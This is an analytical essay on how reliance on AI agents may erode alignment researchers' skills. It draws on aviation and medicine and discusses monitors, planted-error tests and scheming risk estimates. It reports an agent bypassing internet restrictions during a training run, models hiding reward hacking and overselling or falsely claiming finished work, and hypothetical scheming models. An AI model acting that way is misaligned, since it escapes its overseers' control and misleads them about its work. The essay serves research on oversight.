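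The pilot's hand-flying has become less precise, and he hesitates over procedures he used to know by heart. But he returns to the same type of aircraft, with almost the same checklists and standard to meet, so an instructor can test him on last year's tasks and drill him on whatever he has forgotten.

The researcher is also rusty and works more slowly in code she once knew well. But her colleagues now study different models with different software, and they may have found flaws in a method she used to trust. Some of her knowledge is therefore obsolete, and she has to learn things that did not exist when she left.

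This matters for testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot and a researcher each knew 100 things their jobs required, and each forgot 10 during the year. The pilot's job still requires the same 100, so he knows 90, and a refresher course can restore the 10 he forgot. In the researcher's job, 30 of the 100 no longer matter and 30 new ones have replaced them. If she forgot old and still-relevant knowledge at the same rate, she remembers 63 of the 70 things that still matter. A refresher course would restore the other 7, but she would have to learn the 30 new ones from scratch.

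She would score 90 out of 100 on a test from before her leave, which would miss most of the problem. She would score 63 on a test of current work, but anyone who attributed the whole shortfall to forgetting would choose the wrong remedy. For her, unlike the pilot, a comparison with earlier performance combines the effects of forgetting and changes in the job.

Research and aviation differ only in degree in how stable their procedures are. Pilots sometimes move to a new aircraft, and much of a researcher's knowledge lasts, including how to design a control and when to distrust a result that looks too clean. But when a pilot trains for a new aircraft, the manufacturer has already written the manual, whereas the first people to use a new interpretability method are still finding out where it fails. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*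 describes a similar situation in a newer kind of brain imaging, where the technology has advanced faster than the standards for analysing its data, and teams disagree substantially.

A researcher who stays at work but delegates can end up in the same position as the one who went away, because her agents use the new software and she may never learn it. Keeping up depends more on learning new skills than on retaining old ones, so AI's effect on learning matters more for her than for an experienced pilot.

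### Where alignment research is routine

Much empirical alignment work is routine. Researchers start training runs, apply standard evaluations and look for bugs often enough to develop rules for these tasks. The analogy with pilots holds much better for this work.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz after a coding task than those without one. The task was chosen to require learning something new. All 52 participants had more than a year's experience with the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on the model GPT-4o, that could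 write the complete solution.

Participants took the quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, though four of the 26 people without it failed to finish the second task, which everyone with it finished.

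Practice may explain why the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the median participant without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to diagnose errors by working through them. Alignment researchers would have the same problem, since an agent that gets the code right the first time also removes a chance to learn what its mistakes look like.

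The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
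| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the three high-scoring groups averaged about 69%, close to the score of those who had no assistant. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may prevent the harm, but the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant. The more able or more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

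Other trials suggest that how people use an assistant matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises one with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons between kinds of user have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's.

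Shen and Tamkin's participants also had less reason to learn the library than they would have had in a job, and the experiment did not measure whether experienced researchers forget what they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents requiring less human participation would impair learning more than a chat assistant does, but they did not test this.

### What a practice rule for researchers could count

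Shen and Tamkin's study also shows how a rule requiring researchers to practice without AI could fail. In two early trials, about 35% and 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though those in the second trial had been explicitly warned. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An examiner in a simulator can see whether the autopilot is on, but a laboratory that required unaided work would need a comparable way to check.

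The rule would also need a good measure of practice. Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between the nine participants who retyped the assistant's code and the nine who pasted it in, so a quota of hand-typed code would be a poor measure. For routine work, it would be better to count diagnoses. Once a quarter, for example, a researcher could look for a fault that a colleague has hidden in a training run, without using AI. Colleagues could set these exercises at roughly equal difficulty, and they would know the right answer.

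Finding a unit for the knowledge-based part of research is much harder. A laboratory could require everyone to devise three experiments a quarter without AI, but it could not be sure that the experiments were comparable or that they prepared anyone for the next unfamiliar problem. Gan and Gan suggest that designed exercises may replace routine work in maintaining skill, but say that someone must assess, task by task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases that routine work would have provided.

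Laboratories could collect past research mistakes and practise on them, much as reactor operators rehearse specified abnormal events. This would usefully turn some knowledge-based work into rule-based work. But similar practice did not help the pilots Casner and colleagues studied when their instruments failed, and researchers who rehearse old mistakes may be just as unprepared for new ones.

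## Research has no clear moment of takeover

Practice only helps people who know when to use it, and in a cockpit a horn or a light usually signals when. A takeover has five steps. Something goes wrong (the fault), and a signal of it reaches somebody (the alert). That person assumes control (the handover), works out what is wrong (the diagnosis) and fixes it (the recovery). Worries about deskilling mostly concern diagnosis and recovery, but people rarely reach a diagnosis without some kind of alert.

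### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, after an alert had worked correctly. BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, at about 35,000 feet, with 228 people on board. The captain left the cockpit to rest at around 2:02, leaving two copilots at the controls.

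Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer matched. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, with a warning light and a loud sound. The copilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls". The fault, the alert and the handover took a few seconds.

The alert showed that the autopilot was off but not why. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, yet no message on the central display made this clear. At 2:10:16 the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds, so the crew had noticed the main symptom within eleven seconds. But neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. BEA looked at earlier cases of the same failure in cruise and found that other crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either.

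Meanwhile the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started, and it sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but this pilot kept raising it. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The original fault was nearly over by then, since the ice made each speed display wrong for about a minute at most.

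The captain came back at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was still near its cruising height but was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. He had not seen how this happened, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. Around the same moment the stall warning stopped, because the computers discard the readings it depends on when the measured speed drops below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Raising the nose silenced it. The recording ends at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

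The alert and the first handover worked to the extent that a pilot knew at once that he had to fly. The crew then failed to control the flight path, diagnose the stall or recover from it. The later handover to the captain also failed, because he had not been following events and had no time to catch up. All three pilots held the required licences and had made at least six landings in the previous three months. But counting landings did not show that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

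An alarm therefore doesn't guarantee a good takeover. But it did mark when the crew had to act, and an alignment researcher often has no such signal.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan model what happens once an organisation knows that its automated checker has failed. In their model, a reviewer has to decide whether a piece of work contains a specified kind of error. The reviewer has evidence from elementary tests that need no special training, from trained human skill and from the checker. These sources add up:

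*d′*² = baseline + skill + checker

In signal detection theory, *d′* measures how well someone distinguishes faulty work from sound work. It accounts for false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, their chance of catching an error is Φ(*d′* − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Human skill adds little when the checker is good. Suppose an organisation could raise its reviewers' skill from 1 unit to 2, with the baseline at Gan and Gan's value of 0.25. By their formula, detection would rise from about 59% to 68% with a weak checker worth 2.25 units, but only from 99.4% to 99.6% with a strong one worth 16 units. If the strong checker then failed, the same unit of skill would raise detection by 14 percentage points. But the organisation has to pay for practice beforehand, while the checker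 is working and the extra skill seems to add almost nothing.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each chooses how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. The table shows the share of errors each organisation detects after its checker has worked for a long period, and then during a failure.

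| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Checker working | Checker first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Without a checker, people with no task-specific training would detect about 13% of errors, and the organisation with the strong checker starts the failure not far above that level. Carelessness does not explain this, because in the model its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error. Over the long run they miss 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% at the organisation with the weak checker, but during failures they miss 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

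Gan and Gan simulated these outcomes using parameters chosen for illustration. The effect also depends on the checker being a substitute for skill. They acknowledge that a tool could make expertise more valuable if it produces evidence only an expert can interpret.

They also calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors without the checker, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to have any effect. If it starts at exactly 1, it meets the requirement in the first period and then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To meet the requirement in all four periods, it has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. If training took twelve periods to have an effect, it would have to start at 1/0.9¹¹, or about 3.19. A laboratory that needs years to train a good reviewer therefore can't rely on a promise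 to start training when the tools fail.

The model assumes that errors are not timed to exploit an interruption. If they were, the three simulated organisations would miss more errors than they do on average over the long run, because each keeps only the amount of skill that minimises its expected costs. A reserve of the required size would still catch the required share of errors of the specified kind, because it must be in place whenever an interruption could begin. But the reserve calculation also assumes that the organisation recognises the interruption. If it does not, nobody will start the retraining or know that the reserve is in use.

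### One script, three papers and a release

In an invented case, a research agent writes a script to measure how often a model lies about having finished a task. The script gives the model 500 impossible tasks, asks whether it completed each one, and passes each answer to a second model, which grades it as honest or deceptive. If an answer is very long, the grader runs out of space before giving a verdict, and the script records the missing verdict as "honest".

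The model writes short answers, so only 10 of the 500 verdicts are missing. A researcher reads 20 graded answers at random and finds nothing wrong, because a sample that size would include none of those 10 about two times in three. Her paper introduces the test and reports a deception rate of 19.6%.

Another team then trains the model to explain itself more fully. Its answers get longer, and more verdicts are missing. The reported rate drops to 14%, and the team concludes that the training makes models more honest. In a third paper, researchers apply the training to a larger model, get 10%, and conclude that the method works even better at scale. Finally, a laboratory that has set a limit of 10% runs the script on a new model, gets 8%, and releases the model.

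| Stage | Missing verdicts | Deceptive, among answers with a verdict | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 10 of 500 | 98 of 490 (20%) | 19.6% |
| Second paper | 150 of 500 | 70 of 350 (20%) | 14% |
| Third paper | 250 of 500 | 50 of 250 (20%) | 10% |
| Release decision | 300 of 500 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 8% |

If the ungraded answers resembled the graded ones, the models never became more honest.

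It is hard to say when somebody should have taken over. The fault was in the script from the time the agent wrote it, but at first it changed the result by less than half a percentage point. By the second paper the fault mattered, and the team could have wondered why longer answers went with fewer lies. But the result had moved in the direction they hoped for, by a believable amount. Two earlier papers gave the third team a reason to trust the script. The people deciding on the release saw three studies that agreed, and may not have known that all three used the same code.

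The script ran without crashing at every stage. Any of these people could have looked more closely, but nothing indicated who should or when. Even a researcher who had kept all her skills might never have used them on this problem.

A few lines of code could have raised an alarm, for instance by stopping the script when more than 5% of verdicts were missing. The second team would then have had a clear moment to take over. Laboratories can easily build many such checks, but each covers a fault that someone has already thought of. The checks can also fail silently. Gan and Gan note that software can compile even when the scanner meant to analyse it has failed, so work continues without the check.

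Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and should supervise agents while they work. Such supervision would help with an agent that deletes the wrong file. In the invented case, it would have helped only if the person watching had questioned a default setting that made almost no difference at the time.

Cockpits and clinics can lack an alarm too. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator had to notice failed instruments without an alert, and no alarm sounded when the Polish endoscopists missed a polyp on days without detection software. But in both settings, the person knew that the task was theirs at that moment.

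### An alarm for misconduct

AI companies have built one kind of human takeover that starts with an alarm. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system for training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. When the system flags an agent's behaviour, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

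This arrangement names the people who must respond and gives them a deadline. It also has a safe default, which the crew of flight 447 lacked because an aircraft can't pause while its pilots think. But the system is designed to detect misbehavior, so an agent that follows every rule and makes an honest mistake in its statistics would not set it off.

Even this kind of takeover can go wrong. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, staff had expected an automatic stop that never came, and they were then unsure whether the system was meant to end the run. The handover was slow, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after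 a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A laboratory can measure how well its reviewers detect errors without waiting for an alarm. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in some of a set of already verified analyses and asking reviewers to find the faulty ones. Their examples include a sign error, an inappropriate statistical test and leakage of a model's test data into its training data. Software engineers have long planted faults in programs in a similar way to check whether their tests catch them.

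A reviewer who catches 80 of 100 faulty analyses and wrongly rejects 5 of 100 sound ones has a *d′* of about 2.49. The laboratory can repeat the test with and without the automated checker, and can score the checker alone. In Gan and Gan's intermediate organisation, people alone score 2.71 in units of *d′*² and the checker adds 6.25, so together they should score 8.96. If they scored only 7, the reviewers might be deferring to the checker when they should not, or the two might be relying on the same evidence. If the checker stopped working well but still appeared to be running, a fall in its own score on new cases would provide the alert that is otherwise missing.

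Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound analyses, the standard error of the intermediate organisation's *d′*² is about 0.8, while the skill it would lose in one period without practice is only 0.37. A single test can distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one, but it can't show that somebody has become slightly rusty. If each analysis took two hours to review, the test would take one person ten working weeks. Laboratories could pool results across reviewers, but they would then be measuring the group's skill rather than any one person's.

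More basically, the test measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers could score very well on planted sign errors, leakage and bad statistics and still overlook the missing verdicts in the invented script. If somebody had thought of missing verdicts, the laboratory could have added a check for them.

Both copilots of Flight 447 had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. BEA found that the exercise had produced no messages on the central display, whereas the real failure produced many. It thought this might explain why the crew did not connect what they saw with the procedure they had practised. Similarly, reviewers who have learned to spot planted leakage may not recognise leakage that looks different.

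Reviewers may also look harder when they know someone has planted errors. A laboratory could hide a few in ordinary work, provided it kept a record and removed them before anyone relied on the results. It could also ask people outside the team to invent the errors, since they are less likely to share the team's blind spots. The test would then cover more kinds of faults, but still not all of them.

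### Research can stop

Researchers who doubt a result can usually stop and redo the work, but a flight crew cannot do this during a stall. Gan and Gan's framework supports this reply to the warning from aviation, because under it an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay a decision, suspend a service or get independent help in time.

Researchers can also tolerate more false alarms than pilots can, because a laboratory can recheck one sound analysis in five, while an airline could hardly abandon one good landing approach in five. In the simulation, when the checker first fails, reviewers at the organisation with the strong checker detect 21.5% of errors if they wrongly reject 5% of sound work. With the same skill, they detect 50.6% if they wrongly reject 20%. The higher false-alarm rate also roughly halves the skill needed to catch 90% of errors.

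Delay also gives people time to regain their skill. In the table above, the gap between the organisations with the weak and strong checkers shrinks from 53 percentage points at the start of the failure to about 6 points after ten periods.

In the invented case, the error would be easy to correct once somebody noticed the missing verdicts. The teams could give the grader more space, regrade the stored answers and correct their papers. The laboratory could withdraw the released model from its own service, but it could not undo what people had already done with it. If it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could not recall the copies.

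The reply therefore works well for diagnosis and recovery, until somebody acts irreversibly on the result. It works less well for the alert, because even if the three papers had been years apart, researchers with no reason for suspicion would have spent the extra time on more work that relied on the script.

### When a laboratory withdraws its tools

Researchers can face a real moment of takeover if their tools suddenly become unavailable. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. According to Business Standard, the pause would last until the company had confirmed it had closed the gap and had tested its systems further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the second halt in three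 months and that OpenAI expected to need more.

OpenAI's researchers have come to rely on agents. OpenAI said in September that its automated "research intern" could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents did much of that work. If the agents became unavailable, a researcher on one of those teams with a broken experiment would have neither an agent nor office hours to turn to.

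No published account appears to describe how the September pause affected these researchers, so it is only a hypothetical case here. It is also unclear how much of their work stopped, because the wording of the pause covers any tool use by the most capable models. That would include research agents built on those models, but agents built on older models may have stayed available.

Suppose a researcher loses her agents overnight with a dozen experiments half finished. The announcement makes this a recognised interruption, as in Gan and Gan's model. She has to work out from logs what the agents did and which runs she can trust. Like the captain of flight 447, she returns to a situation she did not watch develop, but she can spend a week reconstructing it. If she has forgotten how to debug a training run, she will find out quickly because the run will not work.

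A laboratory could also learn something about deskilling from such a pause, but counting finished experiments would be misleading. Output would fall even if nobody had lost any skill, because people write code more slowly than agents do. A planted-error test during the pause would be more informative, particularly if the same people had taken a comparable one before they started using agents. Gan and Gan warn that a real disruption alone can't show why people performed poorly, since whatever caused it may also have made the work harder. They propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it.

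A laboratory may also need to do more checking when it withdraws its agents. If it withdraws them because one broke the rules, it has some reason to re-examine the others' work, including for deliberately hidden errors. But the withdrawal wouldn't show that the invented script was faulty, and the people who now ran it by hand would keep getting wrong answers.

Researchers don't face a pilot's time pressure, so when they know that something is wrong, they can usually stop, relearn what they need and repeat the work. That makes the warning from aviation less serious for research, but the lack of an alarm makes it more serious, because researchers may not know that anything is wrong. Laboratories can reduce this problem by scheduling takeovers, for example by requiring someone to check the raw answers before every release. In the invented case, a person who read 50 randomly chosen answers and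 their grades would have found about 30 with no verdict.

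## Research lacks an agreed ground truth

In the invented case, anyone who reads the raw answers can find the missing verdicts, because blanks are easy to recognise. Alignment researchers also have to judge things nobody can look up, such as whether a model that passed an honesty test is actually honest. They have much less ground truth to check these judgments against than doctors and pilots do.

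### How clinics and simulators keep score

A pathologist can determine whether a removed polyp was an adenoma, but not how many other adenomas the doctor missed. Researchers estimate that number by examining the same patients twice in succession. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) cites a review of such studies, which estimated that doctors miss 26% of adenomas. Cancers that appear later provide another check. *Variations in Screening Adenoma Detection Rate by Specialty of Physicians* defines an interval cancer as one diagnosed within five years of a clear screening colonoscopy.

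*Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* (2025) compares interval cancers with hospitals' adenoma detection rates among 172,536 people who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test.

| Hospital's detection rate | Patients | Later bowel cancers | Per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38,784 | 557 | 14.4 |
| Middle | 83,742 | 533 | 6.4 |
| High | 50,010 | 146 | 2.9 |

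Some patients may have had longer follow-up than others, which would distort these raw counts, but incidence over time was also highest where detection was poorest. Across the programme, the average detection rate rose from 24.6% in 2004 to 51.3% in 2019. Interval cancers fell from 3.46 to 1.04 per 1,000 people per year between 2004 and 2018.

Researchers can judge pilots against even clearer standards. A simulator logs speed and altitude, and the crew's instructions specify what these should have been. Casner and colleagues made one altimeter fail, so they could tell whether a pilot had correctly identified the fault. On real flights, investigators can use the flight recorders, as they did for flight 447.

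### Tasks on which approval proves little

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, someone can verify success and experts agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

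Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although few people could write down the rule they use. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct. A laboratory could reduce random mistakes by asking ten reviewers and taking the majority view, but this hardly helps if they all make the same mistake.

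Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in it, although they had little evidence for it, so a poll of experts in 1880 would have produced a confident wrong answer. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

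Fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, which aims to improve models' performance. A capabilities researcher can change how a model is trained, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would do something harmful once people relied on it, but she can't safely find out by letting it try. Instead she measures a proxy for the property she cares about, such as how often the model lies on an honesty test, its internal activity, or how well a safety method works on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge how much the proxy implies about that property, and Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgement hard to supervise.

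The overall safety assessment combines these judgements. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers assess the next. The assessment is the estimated probability that the new model is not scheming, that is, not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated, so that about 5% of models given a 5% chance of scheming are in fact scheming. Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they soon learn whether it rained, but nobody has a comparable record of outcomes for safety assessments.

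Broader forecasts about AI have the same problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that existential risk from misalignment could be reduced to 7%, given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. The estimate may be sensible, but it concerns a single outcome in one possible future, so no track record can show whether 7% was better than 2% or 20%.

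Experts also disagree about current models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for an Anthropic audience, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". Part of the disagreement is about words, because the Redwood essay uses "misaligned" in what it calls a "mundane behavioral sense". But before these experts could check their views against a measure like a doctor's detection rate, they would have to agree on what to count.

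Agents can have to make fuzzy judgements even when their instructions seem precise. An agent told to provoke a model into misbehaving has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to read an ambiguous reply and what to report. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 Anthropic's Claude took over almost all writing of research code and most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models said and did. He is optimistic about the trend but thinks fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might become a bottleneck. If researchers stop reading transcripts, they lose practice at deciding what counts as deception, a skill that is harder to assess than coding.

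### A test that may be unsafe to run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why alignment researchers depend on proxies. Griffin wrote it as a note for the Institute's alignment team, and Bowkis and colleagues cite it, so the two works are not independent support for the same view.

Researchers in many fields have to trade the directness of a test against its safety. They can learn most about a drug by giving it to patients, but the patients may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not hold in people. Capabilities research has many options between such extremes. It is hard to say whether an idea for improving a model is good, but researchers can eventually see whether it leads to better benchmark scores. Even a document about company culture might be judged by its effect on profits.

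In alignment research, the most direct test would be to release a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it did, nobody could go back and correct the method. A safer test is to ask people whether a piece of research looks good, but agents trained on those ratings would learn to produce research that looks good whether or not it is good. Griffin thinks it is crucial whether researchers can find tasks with "safe-ish, direct-ish feedback" for alignment. If they can't, automated alignment research may fall behind automated capabilities research even if the alignment problem has a solution. He does not claim that improving capabilities is safe, only that the danger does not come from getting the feedback.

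His comparison with drugs also suggests a partial answer. After testing a drug in a petri dish and before selling it widely, companies try it on small groups, so a bad drug harms few people. An AI lab can similarly release a new model to a few users and limit what it can do. But a scheming model might behave well during the trial because its options were limited, whereas a drug's effect doesn't depend on whether anyone is studying it.

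### Ten favourable papers

Even if every paper is correct, someone can still combine their results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, according to which a model acts like one of the characters it learned from its training text. If the theory is wrong, the papers may all mislead in the same direction.

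Invented numbers make the size of the effect easy to calculate. Before reading ten papers, a laboratory thinks the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the model is not scheming and a 0.4 probability if it is. All ten are favourable.

If the papers are independent, the chance of this happening is:

- not scheming: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107
- scheming: 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.000105

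Because the laboratory started from even odds, the probability of scheming is now 0.000105 / (0.000105 + 0.107), or about 0.1%.

Now add a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case each paper comes out favourable with probability 0.8 whether the model is scheming or not. The chance of ten favourable papers from a model that isn't scheming is still 0.107. For a scheming model it is:

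0.9 × 0.000105 + 0.1 × 0.107 ≈ 0.0108

The probability of scheming is therefore 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.107), or about 9%. The laboratory that treated the papers as independent underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 90.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming, papers independent | Chance of scheming, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
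| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

The shared assumption hardly matters with one paper, but with ten it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, and adding more papers of the same kind cannot bring the risk below one in eleven. Testing the assumption would help far more. If the laboratory could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, ten papers would leave a risk of about 1.1%.

The harm comes from sharing the assumption. If each paper relied on a different assumption with an independent 10% chance of being false, ten favourable papers would leave a risk of only 0.25%. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would see no difference between shared and independent assumptions.

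In practice, nobody knows the figure is 10%, and people may not even know that the papers share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons why errors may be correlated. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and research projects may share methods. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot. Other dependencies are harder to find, because a group of papers can be linked even if no two of them are. For example, when someone tosses two fair coins, there are three facts to record: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

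A laboratory could base its assessment on a few key papers, which would leave fewer dependencies to work out, but it would rely on the judgment of whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that safety engineers use to record which pieces of evidence depend on which. These help only with dependencies that someone has thought of. A cautious reader could give every AI-produced paper less weight, which would reduce the risk of overconfidence but also waste much of the good research.

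### Carlsmith's case for checkable research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science. He says scientists have a fairly strong record of judging one another's work, mainly because they can test ideas by experiment, revise them and test again, and because they can use formal methods, such as checking whether a piece of mathematics is correct. Progress is harder in fields where these methods are weaker. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

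By this standard, alignment researchers are well placed. They can observe a model's behaviour, examine its internals and run new experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith calls the field "an unusually empowered empirical discipline".

One of his examples is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test or training signal in ways its designers did not intend. The researchers trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the training hid the reward hacking without removing it. The experiment exposed, without a disaster, a problem with a method that someone might reasonably have expected to make models safer. But the researchers could discover the problem only because they had another way to tell whether the model was cheating.

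Formal methods have a narrower use. If a researcher proves a theorem about honest agents, others can check the proof, but they still have to judge whether the theorem's definition of honesty fits a real model. Carlsmith considers formal methods less central to this kind of research than experiments.

He also argues that checkable research can help with the rest. Researchers could use questions with known answers to test ways of judging difficult work. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the system's help. In another test, one AI system argues for the true answer and another for a false one, and researchers see which one convinces a judge who doesn't know the answer.

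Researchers could also study how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can mark physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. Researchers could train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3. Carlsmith acknowledges that this doesn't work if the model is scheming or otherwise misleading people about how it will behave.

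He agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had the chance. But people often predict behaviour they have never observed. Before handing Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob will not stab him with it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but confidence in Bob also comes from knowing that billions of people handle knives without stabbing anyone, and there is no such population of superintelligent systems.

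### Where Carlsmith and the Institute disagree

The two sides agree on much. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use, depends partly on judgement, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He also accepts that a serious mistake in a safety case might leave no second chance. Researchers already disagree about which alignment work is good, which he sees as a reason for concern.

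Bowkis and colleagues concede that science has generally progressed despite many individual errors of judgement, because later work often corrected them. They also say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. They propose experiments much like Carlsmith's, using either problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or completed research that an agent has not seen.

Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. disagree partly because they ask different questions, and both could be right. Suppose a training method reduces a model's rate of lying on a test from 20% to 5%. Other researchers can repeat the experiment and check the figures, as Carlsmith expects. Bowkis et al. are more concerned with what the result implies about a more capable model in situations that nobody has tested.

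They differ more sharply on whether success at checkable tasks is good evidence of success at uncheckable ones. Carlsmith hopes that researchers can learn how models generalise and extrapolate from that. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task that nobody can mark. A model might learn to predict the results of honesty tests very well, but this would not help it design a better test if the existing ones do not measure honesty. Level 3 physics is presumably just a harder version of level 2, whereas writing an overall safety assessment may differ from running a test in more than difficulty.

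They also consider different goals. Carlsmith concentrates on AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts and would then help with superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build them mainly through more empirical work. Bowkis and colleagues consider the whole path to superintelligence, and they warn that methods tested on models weaker than people may stop working on stronger ones.

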